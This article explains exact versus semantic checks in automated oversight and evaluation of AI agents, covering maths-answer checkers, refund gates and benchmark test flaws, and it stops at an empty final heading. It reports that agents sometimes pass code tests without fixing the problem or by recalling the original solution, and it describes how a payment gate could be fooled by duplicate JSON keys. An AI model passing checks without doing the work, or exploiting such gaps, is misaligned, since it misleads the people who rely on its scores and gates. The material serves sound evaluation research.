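# Exact matching and semantic interpretation in the automated oversight of AI agents

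## What counts as an exact check, and what counts as interpretation?

Automated oversight of AI uses software to compare what an AI system did with what it should have done. Much of it now concerns AI agents, which are language models that use tools to query databases, edit files, send messages and issue payments, often faster than people can review the results. The overseeing software needs a reference, which is the answer, state or list of actions it compares the agent's output with, and a rule for deciding when the two match.

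A strict check applies a fixed rule to the form of an output or to a recorded state. It calls no model and always returns the same verdict for the same input. A semantic check judges an output by its estimated meaning, using a synonym list, a numerical representation of the text or another language model. A strict check may fail a correct refund over a stray character, while a semantic check may pass a wrong refund because its wording is close to that of a correct one.

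### From record to verdict

In most checks, the software records what the agent did, extracts the part that matters, normalises it (rewrites it into a common form) and compares the result with the reference.

Evaluators have to choose what to record about an agent's run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, the state the agent leaves in its environment. If a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

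When a scorer has to extract an answer from an output before checking it, the extraction alone can decide the verdict. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has scorers that search an output for a set pattern, such as the word "ANSWER" followed by a letter. Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a response that lacks the pattern counts as incorrect, even if the right answer appears elsewhere in it. But when a language model does the grading and its verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the sample unscored and drops it from the average, so the agent's score isn't lowered.

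Developers run such pipelines in evaluation, where the verdicts add up to a score, and in training, where the verdict becomes a reward that pushes the model towards whatever passes. They also use them as gates, which check an action before it takes effect and can block it, and on logs, to find faults or misconduct afterwards. The same comparison can serve in all four settings, but a mistake that would distort a score in an evaluation could wrongly release or hold up a payment at a gate.

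### The ladder of comparisons

Berners-Lee (2005), in *URI Generic Syntax*, the standard for web addresses, arranges the ways of comparing two addresses as a "comparison ladder". It starts with cheap tests that miss many true matches and climbs to costlier tests that miss fewer. The picture also fits checks on AI outputs, with some rungs added at the top:

1. Identical bytes. The output passes only if it agrees with the reference byte for byte.
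2. Case and whitespace folded. The software lowercases both texts and removes or evens out spaces and line breaks, then compares.
3. Parsed structure. A parser turns both texts into objects, lists, numbers and strings, and the software compares those and ignores the layout.
4. Numeric tolerance, symbolic equality or execution. Two numbers may differ by a set margin, an algebra program may show that two formulas are equal, or the software may run the agent's code and look at the result.
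5. Synonym list. A table names words that count as interchangeable, such as "refund" and "reimbursement".
6. Embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text, placed so that texts which people use in similar ways lie close together. The output passes if it lies close enough to the reference.
7. LLM judge. A language model, prompted or trained for the purpose, reads the output and gives a verdict, with biases of its own.

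The first four levels are strict, and the last three are semantic. Like a strict check, a synonym list produces the same result every time, but its author had to estimate in advance what the words mean.

On the web standard's ladder of comparison methods, the only drawback of a higher rung is more computing time. Berners-Lee asks for methods that reduce missed matches "while strictly avoiding false positives", so a higher rung should recover true matches without admitting false ones. Synonym lists, embeddings and LLM judges also recover correct outputs that stricter checks reject, but they lack that guarantee and can accept wrong ones too.

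A published "exact match" score may come from a character-for-character comparison or from one that ignores some differences between the texts. The scorer called "exact" in AISI's *Standard Scorers* normalises both texts before comparing them, and NVIDIA's *Scoring* describes its "exact_match" function as a normalised string comparison. An example in *scoring and metrics*, part of the documentation for the benchmarking package lm-evaluation-harness, configures an "exact_match" metric to ignore case, commas and dollar signs.

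A single task can use several kinds of check. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a customer-service task in which software checks that the agent called the refund tool with an amount of at most 100 and that the system's records show the refund as processed. A language model then grades whether the agent showed empathy.

### One refund, compared four ways

Suppose that an agent should refund 40.00 US dollars on order A-1001. The reference holds this action in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

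`{"action": "refund", "order": "A-1001", "amount": 40.00, "currency": "USD"}`

In the first case, the agent produces the same four entries in a different order. A byte comparison fails the output, even after folding case and whitespace, but a comparison of the parsed objects passes it. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of name and value pairs, so a check that ignores the order loses no information. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) describes another method, which sorts the keys, removes whitespace between tokens and writes each number in one fixed way, after which a byte comparison is enough.

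Next, suppose the agent writes 40 where the reference has 40.00. The verdict now depends on which specification the developers adopt. Bray specifies how to write a number but has no rule that 40 equals 40.00. A parallel standard for the same syntax, *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* from TC39 (the committee that maintains the JavaScript language), calls JSON "agnostic about the semantics of numbers". It also leaves the meaning of key order to other specifications. *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for describing JSON data, settles both points. Key order is insignificant, and two numbers are equal if they have the same mathematical value, so trailing zeros don't matter. Software is split in the same way. The Java library Jackson treats 1 and 1.0 as different, and java-json-tools' *JsonNumEquals* documents an add-on made specifically to treat them as equal.

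If the tool instead carries the amount as text, in quotation marks, "40" and "40.00" are different values under *JSON Schema*, which compares strings character by character. This is realistic because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds decimal fractions and, as Rundgren and colleagues point out, applications that handle money would presumably avoid it. Their own example code stores an amount as a string. The developers then also need the refund tool's schema. If it defines the field as a decimal amount, the specification still determines whether the two values match.

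The third output gives the amount as "$40" and names no currency. The JSON specifications don't define what a dollar sign means, and several countries call their currency the dollar, so someone has to decide that this one is American. Ready-made software can skip that decision. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, Inspect's numeric matching strips the signs $, € and £ before it compares, so "$40" and "€40" would both match 40. That is harmless in a school arithmetic problem, but in a refund the currency is one of the facts being checked. Inspect does keep the percent sign, because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6.

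With a documented default, the checker would not have to decide what a missing value means. If the refund tool's schema allowed a dollar sign and made US dollars the default currency, "$40" would be a permitted way to write the reference value. Similarly, an http address that includes port 80 is equivalent to the same address without a port, because the specification makes 80 the default.

Finally, suppose the agent produces "store credit for forty dollars". Converting "forty" to 40 takes only a small table of number words, but "store credit" is harder. With a synonym list, whoever wrote the list decides whether store credit counts as a refund. An embedding model may well place the two phrases close together, since people use both when they return goods. An LLM judge could accept or reject the phrase, depending on its instructions. The customer who expected 40 dollars on a bank card has not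 received them, so accepting the phrase is an error against this reference. A shop whose policy counts credit as a form of refund would want a different reference. The phrase also leaves out the order number, so a check that accepts it depends on an unstated assumption about which order the agent meant.

### A working boundary

The specifications in this example do not establish that 40 and "$40" mean the same thing. This suggests calling a normalisation syntactic if the format's specification guarantees that it preserves meaning, and interpretive if it needs a claim about words or intentions. Sorting the keys of a JSON object is then syntactic, while reading a bare "$40" as US dollars is interpretive, even if that reading seems obvious in a US shop.

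Standards bodies make similar distinctions. Berners-Lee tells software not to remove certain empty parts of an address "unless licensed to do so by the scheme specification". Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, calls an identifier absolute if software can compare it byte by byte, definite if it has one well-specified comparison algorithm, and indefinite, like a human name, if it has none. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* describes a strict and a looser kind of equivalence in plain text. An accented letter encoded as one character is strictly equivalent to the same letter followed by a separate accent, and programs should always treat the two encodings as equal. Applying the looser kind loses information, and the Consortium recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers.

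Lowercasing text can be part of an exact check or an act of interpretation, depending on the text. In a web address, the standard makes case irrelevant in the host name, so lowercasing it is exact, but case matters by default in the path that follows, so the standard doesn't justify lowercasing that part. English has no such standard. Lowercasing "Madison" will rarely cause a problem, while lowercasing "Polish" can change the word. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka accepts ignoring case in short factual answers if the evaluation fixes its normalisation rules in advance, rather than adjusting them after seeing the model's mistakes. That is sound advice, but it implies that ignoring case is a judgment about the task.

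This is a working definition, and the middle rungs are open to dispute. 1/2 equals 0.5 by arithmetic, but a question may have asked for a fraction. Anthropic reports a benchmark that rejected "96.12" where the grader expected 96.124991…, and no file format can determine how many decimals are enough. Members of the JSON standards community have also disagreed about where syntax ends. In the mailing-list thread *[Json] Response to Statement from W3C TAG*, one participant argued that whether "77" stands for seventy-seven or for sixty-three (its value in base eight) has no bearing on whether it is a well-formed JSON number. The boundary also applies to individual normalisations rather than whole checks, since a strict check that strips dollar signs follows a fixed rule but still contains someone's interpretation.

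A specification's guarantee holds only if everyone involved applies the same rules. Thaler describes a company that creates accounts on an outside service. The company's software treats "alice#stuff" and "alice" as different accounts, but the service ignores everything after the # sign. A malicious employee can therefore register "alice#stuff", obtain a valid token for it and open Alice's account. An agent's gate could fail in the same way. JSON does not strictly forbid two entries named "amount" in one object, and Bray warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives them. If the gate reads the first amount and the payment system reads the last, the gate could approve a payment of 40 dollars while the shop pays 4,000.

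### Two ways to be wrong

A check that returns pass or fail has four possible results:

| | Output is correct or allowed | Output is wrong or forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts it | True acceptance | False acceptance |
| Check rejects it | False rejection | True rejection |

Two ratios summarize the table. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, or true acceptances divided by all acceptances. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, or true acceptances divided by the sum of true acceptances and false rejections.

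Suppose an agent processes 100 refunds, 80 of them correctly. A strict check accepts 60 of the correct refunds and none of the wrong ones, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. A semantic check accepts 76 of the correct refunds and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Its recall is 95% and its precision is about 93%, but it accepts 30% of the wrong refunds. If the semantic check errs at the same rates on a worse agent, with 20 correct refunds and 80 wrong, it accepts 19 correct refunds and 24 wrong ones. Recall is still 95%, but precision falls to 44%. Precision depends on how often the agent is right as well as on the check, so a precision figure from one agent does not carry over to another.

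Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive and a false rejection a false negative, which works only when "positive" means a pass. AISI uses the terms this way for Inspect's "cascade" function, which runs cheap scorers first and stops at the first one that marks an answer correct. The function assumes that the cheap scorers "do not produce false positives". For monitors that look for misconduct, the terms are reversed because "positive" means a flag. Microsoft's *pyrit.score*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for testing AI systems, lists a scorer that searches outputs for keywords about weaponising anthrax. A false positive there is a harmless text that the scorer flagged, which is a false rejection. Precision and recall also change meaning, since for a monitor they usually describe the flags.

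Thaler shows that when a match grants access, a mistaken match lets an intruder in, and when a match denies access, as on a block list, a mistaken match shuts out a legitimate user. Missed matches have the opposite effects. Strict comparison tends to miss matches, so it is the cautious choice only where a match grants access. For example, a refund gate might compare order numbers by exact text against a list that contains "A-1001". If the list is of approved orders, the gate will hold up a legitimate request for "a-1001". If the list is of disputed orders to block, the gate will let "a-1001" through, and if the payment system ignores case, the shop will refund the disputed order.

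## Why do exact checks reject correct answers?

A strict checker of short answers extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer as text, a number or a formula. A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are short and developers routinely use checkers to score and train models.

### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

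Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found errors at every step of marking a maths test on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The test had 1,324 hard problems. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), models had to finish with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The software extracted the answer, converted it into a formula with the algebra program SymPy and compared the result with the reference answer.

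Many models solved the problem but didn't state the answer in the wording the software searched for. One wrote "So it's `\frac{1}{9}`", which is one ninth in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The software found no answer and marked the output wrong. It also missed answers inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that DeepSeek's models typically use to draw a box around their answers.

The software extracted other answers but failed to convert them correctly. It could not read "100%", "(23)" or a range of numbers in interval notation, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. In the comparison step, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and did the same with "k = 1" and 1. It also did not recognise that the sets {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} have the same members.

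Hugging Face replaced this checker with its own library, Math-Verify, and scored all 3,751 models again. The average model gained 61 solved problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but scores more than doubled for Alibaba's Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's. The top 20 changed completely, because the old checker had partly ranked models by how well they copied a sentence.

The choice of extraction rule can affect a score more than most differences between models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school maths problems once, then scored the saved outputs with three rules. A rule that takes the last number in the output marked 1,192 answers correct (90.37%). A stricter rule, which takes only the number after an agreed marker, marked 1,159 correct (87.87%). A loose rule that looks for certain phrases or an equals sign marked 720 correct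 (54.59%), presumably because it often picked up an intermediate result. A looser rule therefore does not always recover more correct answers. The last-number rule scored highest but may not be the most accurate, since the last number in an output can match the reference by coincidence.

Verma also shows a failure that happens before extraction. The same model scored 0.08% when its outputs were capped at eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% when the cap was 1,024. The checker correctly rejected the short outputs because they contained no correct answer, but the 0.08% score was almost useless as a measure of the model's ability in maths.

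### Xin's audit of four checkers

To count false rejections, researchers need to know which answers are correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoids the need for a human or model judge by rewriting a reference answer in a way that keeps its meaning by construction, for example by adding a full stop or using another LaTeX command for the same fraction. A checker that rejects the rewrite has made a mistake. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

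Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, in 14 groups, to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from public maths datasets. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the dataset answers, too few to test. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total. The table shows how the checkers handled the rewrites that preserve meaning.

| Checker | What it compares | Accepted, of all rewrites | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of those judged |
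|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | Cleaned-up text | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-stage cascade | Exact text, then numbers, then formulas in SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | Parsed LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | Parsed plain formulas | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify settings gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs of reference and rewrite. Two teams that both report using Math-Verify may therefore have used very different checkers. Hugging Face had earlier reported that an evaluation tool accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to LaTeX parsing. Xin's results suggest that this figure describes one implementation and is a poor measure of how hard the task is.

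#### The contract matrix

Xin sorts the rewrites into three classes. Certified rewrites are mathematically identical to the reference and of a kind the checker is supposed to handle, so every rejection counts as a false rejection. Contract-dependent rewrites put the answer in a box, add a unit or place "The answer is" in front of it. Whether a checker should accept these depends on what its developers built it to read, so Xin reports the results without counting rejections as errors. Meaning-changing rewrites alter the answer, for example by adding one to a number, so every acceptance counts as a false acceptance.

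Xin's contract matrix lists which groups of rewrites each checker is meant to handle. A normaliser that wasn't designed to extract answers isn't faulty if it rejects a boxed answer. Like the JSON specifications in the refund example, the matrix settles which differences the software is supposed to ignore. However, Xin had to fill it in, and calls the assignments a judgement call that others can contest.

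These assignments affect the headline figures. Each rate in the 53.8% to 95.2% range covers only the groups inside that checker's contract, although Xin describes the range as coming from identical inputs. The DeepSeek-Math normaliser rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction (such as 12/36 for 1/3), but its rate excludes both groups. Over all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites, its acceptance rate would be about 87%, roughly the same as the cascade's. The rate for Math-Verify's plain-expression setting would fall to about 42%. Without the generated answers, the published rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade's rate is slightly higher than the normaliser's.

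The differences are even larger on the contract-dependent rewrites. Math-Verify's default setting accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, while the DeepSeek-Math normaliser accepted none. Math-Verify's default setting also accepted every number in scientific notation, while its plain-expression setting accepted none. Xin declines to call these results defects, which is fair to the checkers' developers. But a team whose model boxes its answers will have the same number of correct answers rejected whether or not the results are called defects.

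#### Full stops and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the certified failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. When the reference answer was `\frac{1}{2}`, both settings rejected the same text followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the main problem is text cleaning, which is easy to fix, and that difficult mathematical notation matters much less.

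The 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of rewrites, though. About half of the meaning-preserving rewrites (15,704 of 31,266) changed whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so an individual set was about as likely to fail, but the test included far fewer sets. Xin also notes that real models don't produce every variant equally often, so the audit can't measure how many points any particular model loses.

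#### Coverage

The cascade accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and never rejected one. It crashed or ran out of time on the other 12.7%, which included every set and every unreduced fraction. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict, separately from accuracy.

If crashes counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer of some kind would appear to catch them all. Counting crashes separately also shows developers what to repair. The cascade needs a parser that can read more notation, while Math-Verify reads everything and needs better rules for what counts as equal. The difference may not matter for the model under test, because software that gives no credit after a crash still marks a correct answer wrong.

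#### When 10,001 passes for 10,000

People often assume that strict checks never accept a wrong answer. Inspect's cascade function, for instance, relies on its cheap scorers not doing so. Xin found a counterexample in the numeric stage of the three-stage cascade, which accepts an answer x for a reference r if the two differ by at most one part in 10,000:

|x − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

For a reference of 100, the permitted error is 0.01, so the check correctly rejects 101. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted error is 1, so the check accepts 10,001. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287.

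The overall false-acceptance rate was 16.0%, but that average is of little use because the rate would be zero on a test with only small answers and 100% on one with only large answers. A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements, whose errors often grow with their size, but it is wrong for counts and identifiers. If a refund gate compared order numbers this way, it would treat orders 20431 and 20432 as the same.

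### Error rates on real outputs

Xin's rewrites show what a checker can get wrong. To measure how often it makes mistakes in practice, researchers need answers that models wrote, labelled as correct or incorrect. In the largest studies, another language model did most of the labelling.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to questions from four maths datasets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth, broader dataset. Their verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's: Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.93. This makes the labels the best supported among the studies here, although the two annotators were classmates who worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o.

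Huang and colleagues ran three rule-based checkers on answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On the maths datasets, precision was at least 0.99 after rounding, so almost everything that the checkers accepted was correct. Recall was lower:

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly text matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
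| Qwen-Math (parses LaTeX) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify (parses LaTeX) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The last column comes from a dataset that also covers subjects such as physics and finance, where answers take many more forms. Even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct answers in this dataset. Precision remained high, at 0.98 for Math-Verify and 1.00 for the other two checkers.

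A checker with high precision can still accept a larger share of wrong answers than its precision suggests. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. If 80 of every 100 answers were correct, it would accept about 70 of those and just under one of the 20 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of around 4%.

Recall also fell as the models improved. It averaged 0.92 for the two models that write out long chains of reasoning, well below the figure for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and so harder for rules to recognise. A strict checker can therefore understate a new model's progress on the questions older models could not solve.

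In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. A DeepSeek model answered problems from a collection of more than 250,000, and the rule-based Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 of its answers. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged the rejected answers again, and both judged about 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one error.

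Requiring both models to agree probably makes the count conservative, since it leaves out correct answers that only one model recognised. The hand check can't show how many such answers there were, because it covered only answers that both models had passed. The study also excluded outputs without a boxed answer, so it doesn't cover failed extraction.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The two can differ widely. In the refund example, the strict check rejected 20 correct refunds and 20 wrong ones, so half of its rejections were mistakes, although it rejected only 25% of the correct refunds. With the worse agent, which got only 20 of 100 refunds right, the same check would reject 5 correct refunds and 80 wrong ones. It would still reject 25% of the correct refunds, but only about 6% of its rejections would be mistakes.

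Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the lowest agreement of the three in *General-Reasoner*. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. A small language model that they had trained as a checker accepted 78.7%. The comparison favours the small model, because its training data included Gemini's own verdicts. The 22.2% is also measured against Gemini's verdicts, so any wrong answer that Gemini accepted and the rules rejected counts as a false rejection.

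Agreement varied with the type of answer. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and on answers in words, which have no fixed layout. It made mistakes even on multiple-choice questions, because a model may write out the text of an option when the reference has only its letter. The gap between the two checkers was widest in subjects such as physics and engineering, and narrower in economics, where more of the questions were multiple choice.

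Ma and colleagues also built WebInstruct-Verified, the dataset on which Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 47% for Math-Verify. The gap between 22% and 47% may come from different answers, a different labelling model or different library settings. Xin's audit shows that the settings can matter a great deal.

In another case, the labels came from the checking system itself. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of textbook and olympiad problems, uses a rule-based checker first and sends every answer it rejects to a DeepSeek model. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and the model accepted another 1,753. From these counts, *StudyBench* reports a recall of 29.65% and a precision of 1 for the rules. But the precision is an assumption, because no one checked the 739 answers that the rules accepted, and the recall depends on the accuracy of the DeepSeek model's verdicts.

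The reference answers can also be wrong, which a better comparison rule can't fix. Xu and colleagues found three questions with incorrect reference answers during their review. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that set out to collect a model's wrong answers for use as bad training labels. Of the answers collected, 16.4% were actually correct, because the reference was incomplete or the checker had failed to match equivalent answers.

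### Looser rules and their cost

Researchers encountered the trade-off between the two kinds of error before most of this work on maths. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. One instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold by adding asterisks, a plain text match rejects the response.

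IFEval therefore gives two scores. The strict score is based on the response as the model wrote it. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of the response: the original, and one for each way of removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The response passes if any version passes. GPT-4 followed all the instructions in 76.89% of prompts under the strict rule and 79.30% under the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 46.95%.

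The loose score can never be lower than the strict one, since the original response is one of the eight versions, but not all of the increase comes from correcting wrong rejections. Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose rule probably also accepts responses that break an instruction. For example, if a model must avoid commas and opens with "Sure, here it is:", deleting the first line removes the comma and the response passes. The two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from these wrong acceptances. Zhou and colleagues present the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

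### Which rejections need interpretation?

Software can prevent many false rejections without guessing what an answer means. It can drop a full stop after a formula, read an answer inside a box and treat two LaTeX commands for the same fraction as equivalent. An algebra program can confirm that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3. If the checker has the list of options for a multiple-choice question, it can match the text of an option to its letter.

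Other cases depend on the question. Xu and colleagues sort false rejections into seven broad types, with example pairs, and some of the examples are debatable:

- The reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the model writes "odd". This is fine if the question asks what kind of number it must be.
- The reference is 1.27% and the model writes 1.3%. Whether that is close enough depends on the precision that the question called for.
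- The reference is 3.14 and the model writes 3,14. In much of Europe this is the same number, but it could also be a list of two numbers.
- The reference is x₁, x₂ and the model writes x¹, x². Here the raised figures would normally mean powers, so a strict examiner might well fail the answer.

Xu and colleagues chose an interpretation of such pairs when they listed them as false rejections. Some of the errors that studies attribute to checkers may be disagreements about how strict the check should be.

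Some differences in units can be resolved by conversion alone, but others require context. Ma and colleagues describe a physics question about work where the reference is 4.9 J and the model answers 4.9 N·m. The two units are equal by definition, so a conversion table would be enough. Converting 45° to π/4 radians is also simple arithmetic, but the checker needs to be told that the bare π/4 in the reference is an angle. When the unit is missing, the checker has to use the question. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a rule for a reference of 6.79 Nm and an answer of 6.79. The rule accepts the bare number only if the question asks for newton metres and the answer contains a single final number. If it finds several final numbers or an unsupported unit, it abstains so that another check can take over.

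The studies disagree on which cause is most common. In Xin's audit it was whitespace and punctuation, while Xu and colleagues found that it was differences in natural language, followed by formatting and then notation. Much of this disagreement comes from the test material. Half of Xin's rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, and phrases such as "The answer is" fell outside the certified class. Xu and colleagues studied answers that a model had written freely, so their ranking is the better guide to practice, although a language model assigned the categories.

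The recall figures from Huang and colleagues suggest that better parsing prevents many false rejections on some datasets but leaves many on others. On DeepscaleR, the text-matching checker rejected 14% of correct answers and the two that parse LaTeX rejected about 6%, so parsing removed more than half of the false rejections. On WebInstruct-Verified, the text-matching checker rejected 65% of correct answers, and the better of the two parsers still rejected 42%. Further rules for units, lists and option letters would recover some of those answers, but for others, as in the "odd" example, a checker has to understand the question before it can accept the answer.

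## Why do exact checks misjudge agents' actions and code?

A maths problem usually has one answer that a model can write in many ways. An agent's task may have several correct results and many routes to each, but the reference often records only one, so a check can reject good work even when its comparison is accurate.

### How strict checks work on actions

The most direct method compares the agent's tool calls, including their arguments, with a reference list of the calls it should make. Suppose the reference for the refund on order A-1001 is a lookup of the order followed by a refund of 40 dollars. If an agent looks up the customer first, a comparison of the full lists fails it for the extra call, even though the customer gets the right amount.

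End-state scoring lets an agent take any steps that lead to the same final state as the reference actions. TAU-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, replays the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. If a customer asked for any aisle seat and the reference booked 14C, an agent that booked 15C would fail.

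The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with expected values. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that the developers of open-source Python projects have already fixed. The agent receives the problem report and the code from before the fix. Its patch (a change to the code) must pass tests that failed before the developers' fix and still pass tests of features that already worked. The agent does not see either set of tests.

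Checks on web tasks mix several methods. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes the methods used in WebArena, a popular benchmark with working copies of shopping, forum and other websites. If the task is a question, the software checks that the agent's answer equals or contains the reference answer, though for some questions an LLM judge compares the two. If the task is to change something, the software compares the final page's address with a reference address or reads selected parts of the changed page.

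### Tests that reject working code

To create SWE-bench Verified, a fairer version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests survived this review. The company audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

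In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to change pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams show the types written in the code. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers added in their own solution. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails before any test runs.

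Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. One task from the algebra program SymPy is based on a change that fixed three separate problems, but its description covers only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks show that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty, but the share could be higher because the audit skipped 362 tasks. The selection also made the engineers more likely to find tests that are too strict, which make models fail, than tests that accept bad code, which let models pass.

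If the 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best reported score of 80.9%. But a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test that a competent programmer who has never seen the fix would fail. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests use a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't require. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release history. The model also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

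### Tests that accept incomplete code

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

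The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

The "broken" label covers faults with opposite effects. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions mostly cause false rejections. Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances because they check too little of the requested feature. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Without those tasks, the two totals for broken tasks would be roughly 25% and 23%. So most of the disagreement between the reviews was about tests that accept too much.

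*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong, came to a similar figure for overly strict tests. It estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because their descriptions are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow, with some tests requiring exact class names.

Models sometimes pass broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 144, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agent-assisted review judged broken. It may have passed them by writing incomplete code, guessing a hidden name or remembering the original solution, and the score is the same in each case.

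*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of faulty code that passes a test. Seaborn, a Python plotting library, had a bug when fitting curves to data with missing values. The test for the fix blanks out whole rows, so x and y are always missing together. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes missing x values and missing y values separately. The patch passes the test, but it stops with an error if a row lacks only its y value.

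Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed the tests on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without fixing the problem. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect in KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors. Its tests vary the numbers fed to the code but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

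Adding tests can raise coverage, but each new test may also require some detail of the original solution. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent instead follows recipes from experts to write tests adapted to each submitted solution. This should allow for a different function name, but it replaces a strict check with a semantic one. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks leaderboard operators to publish their audit results and the hidden requirements in their tests. This wouldn't fix the tests, but it would let readers discount the affected tasks.

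### When a recorded failure is wrong

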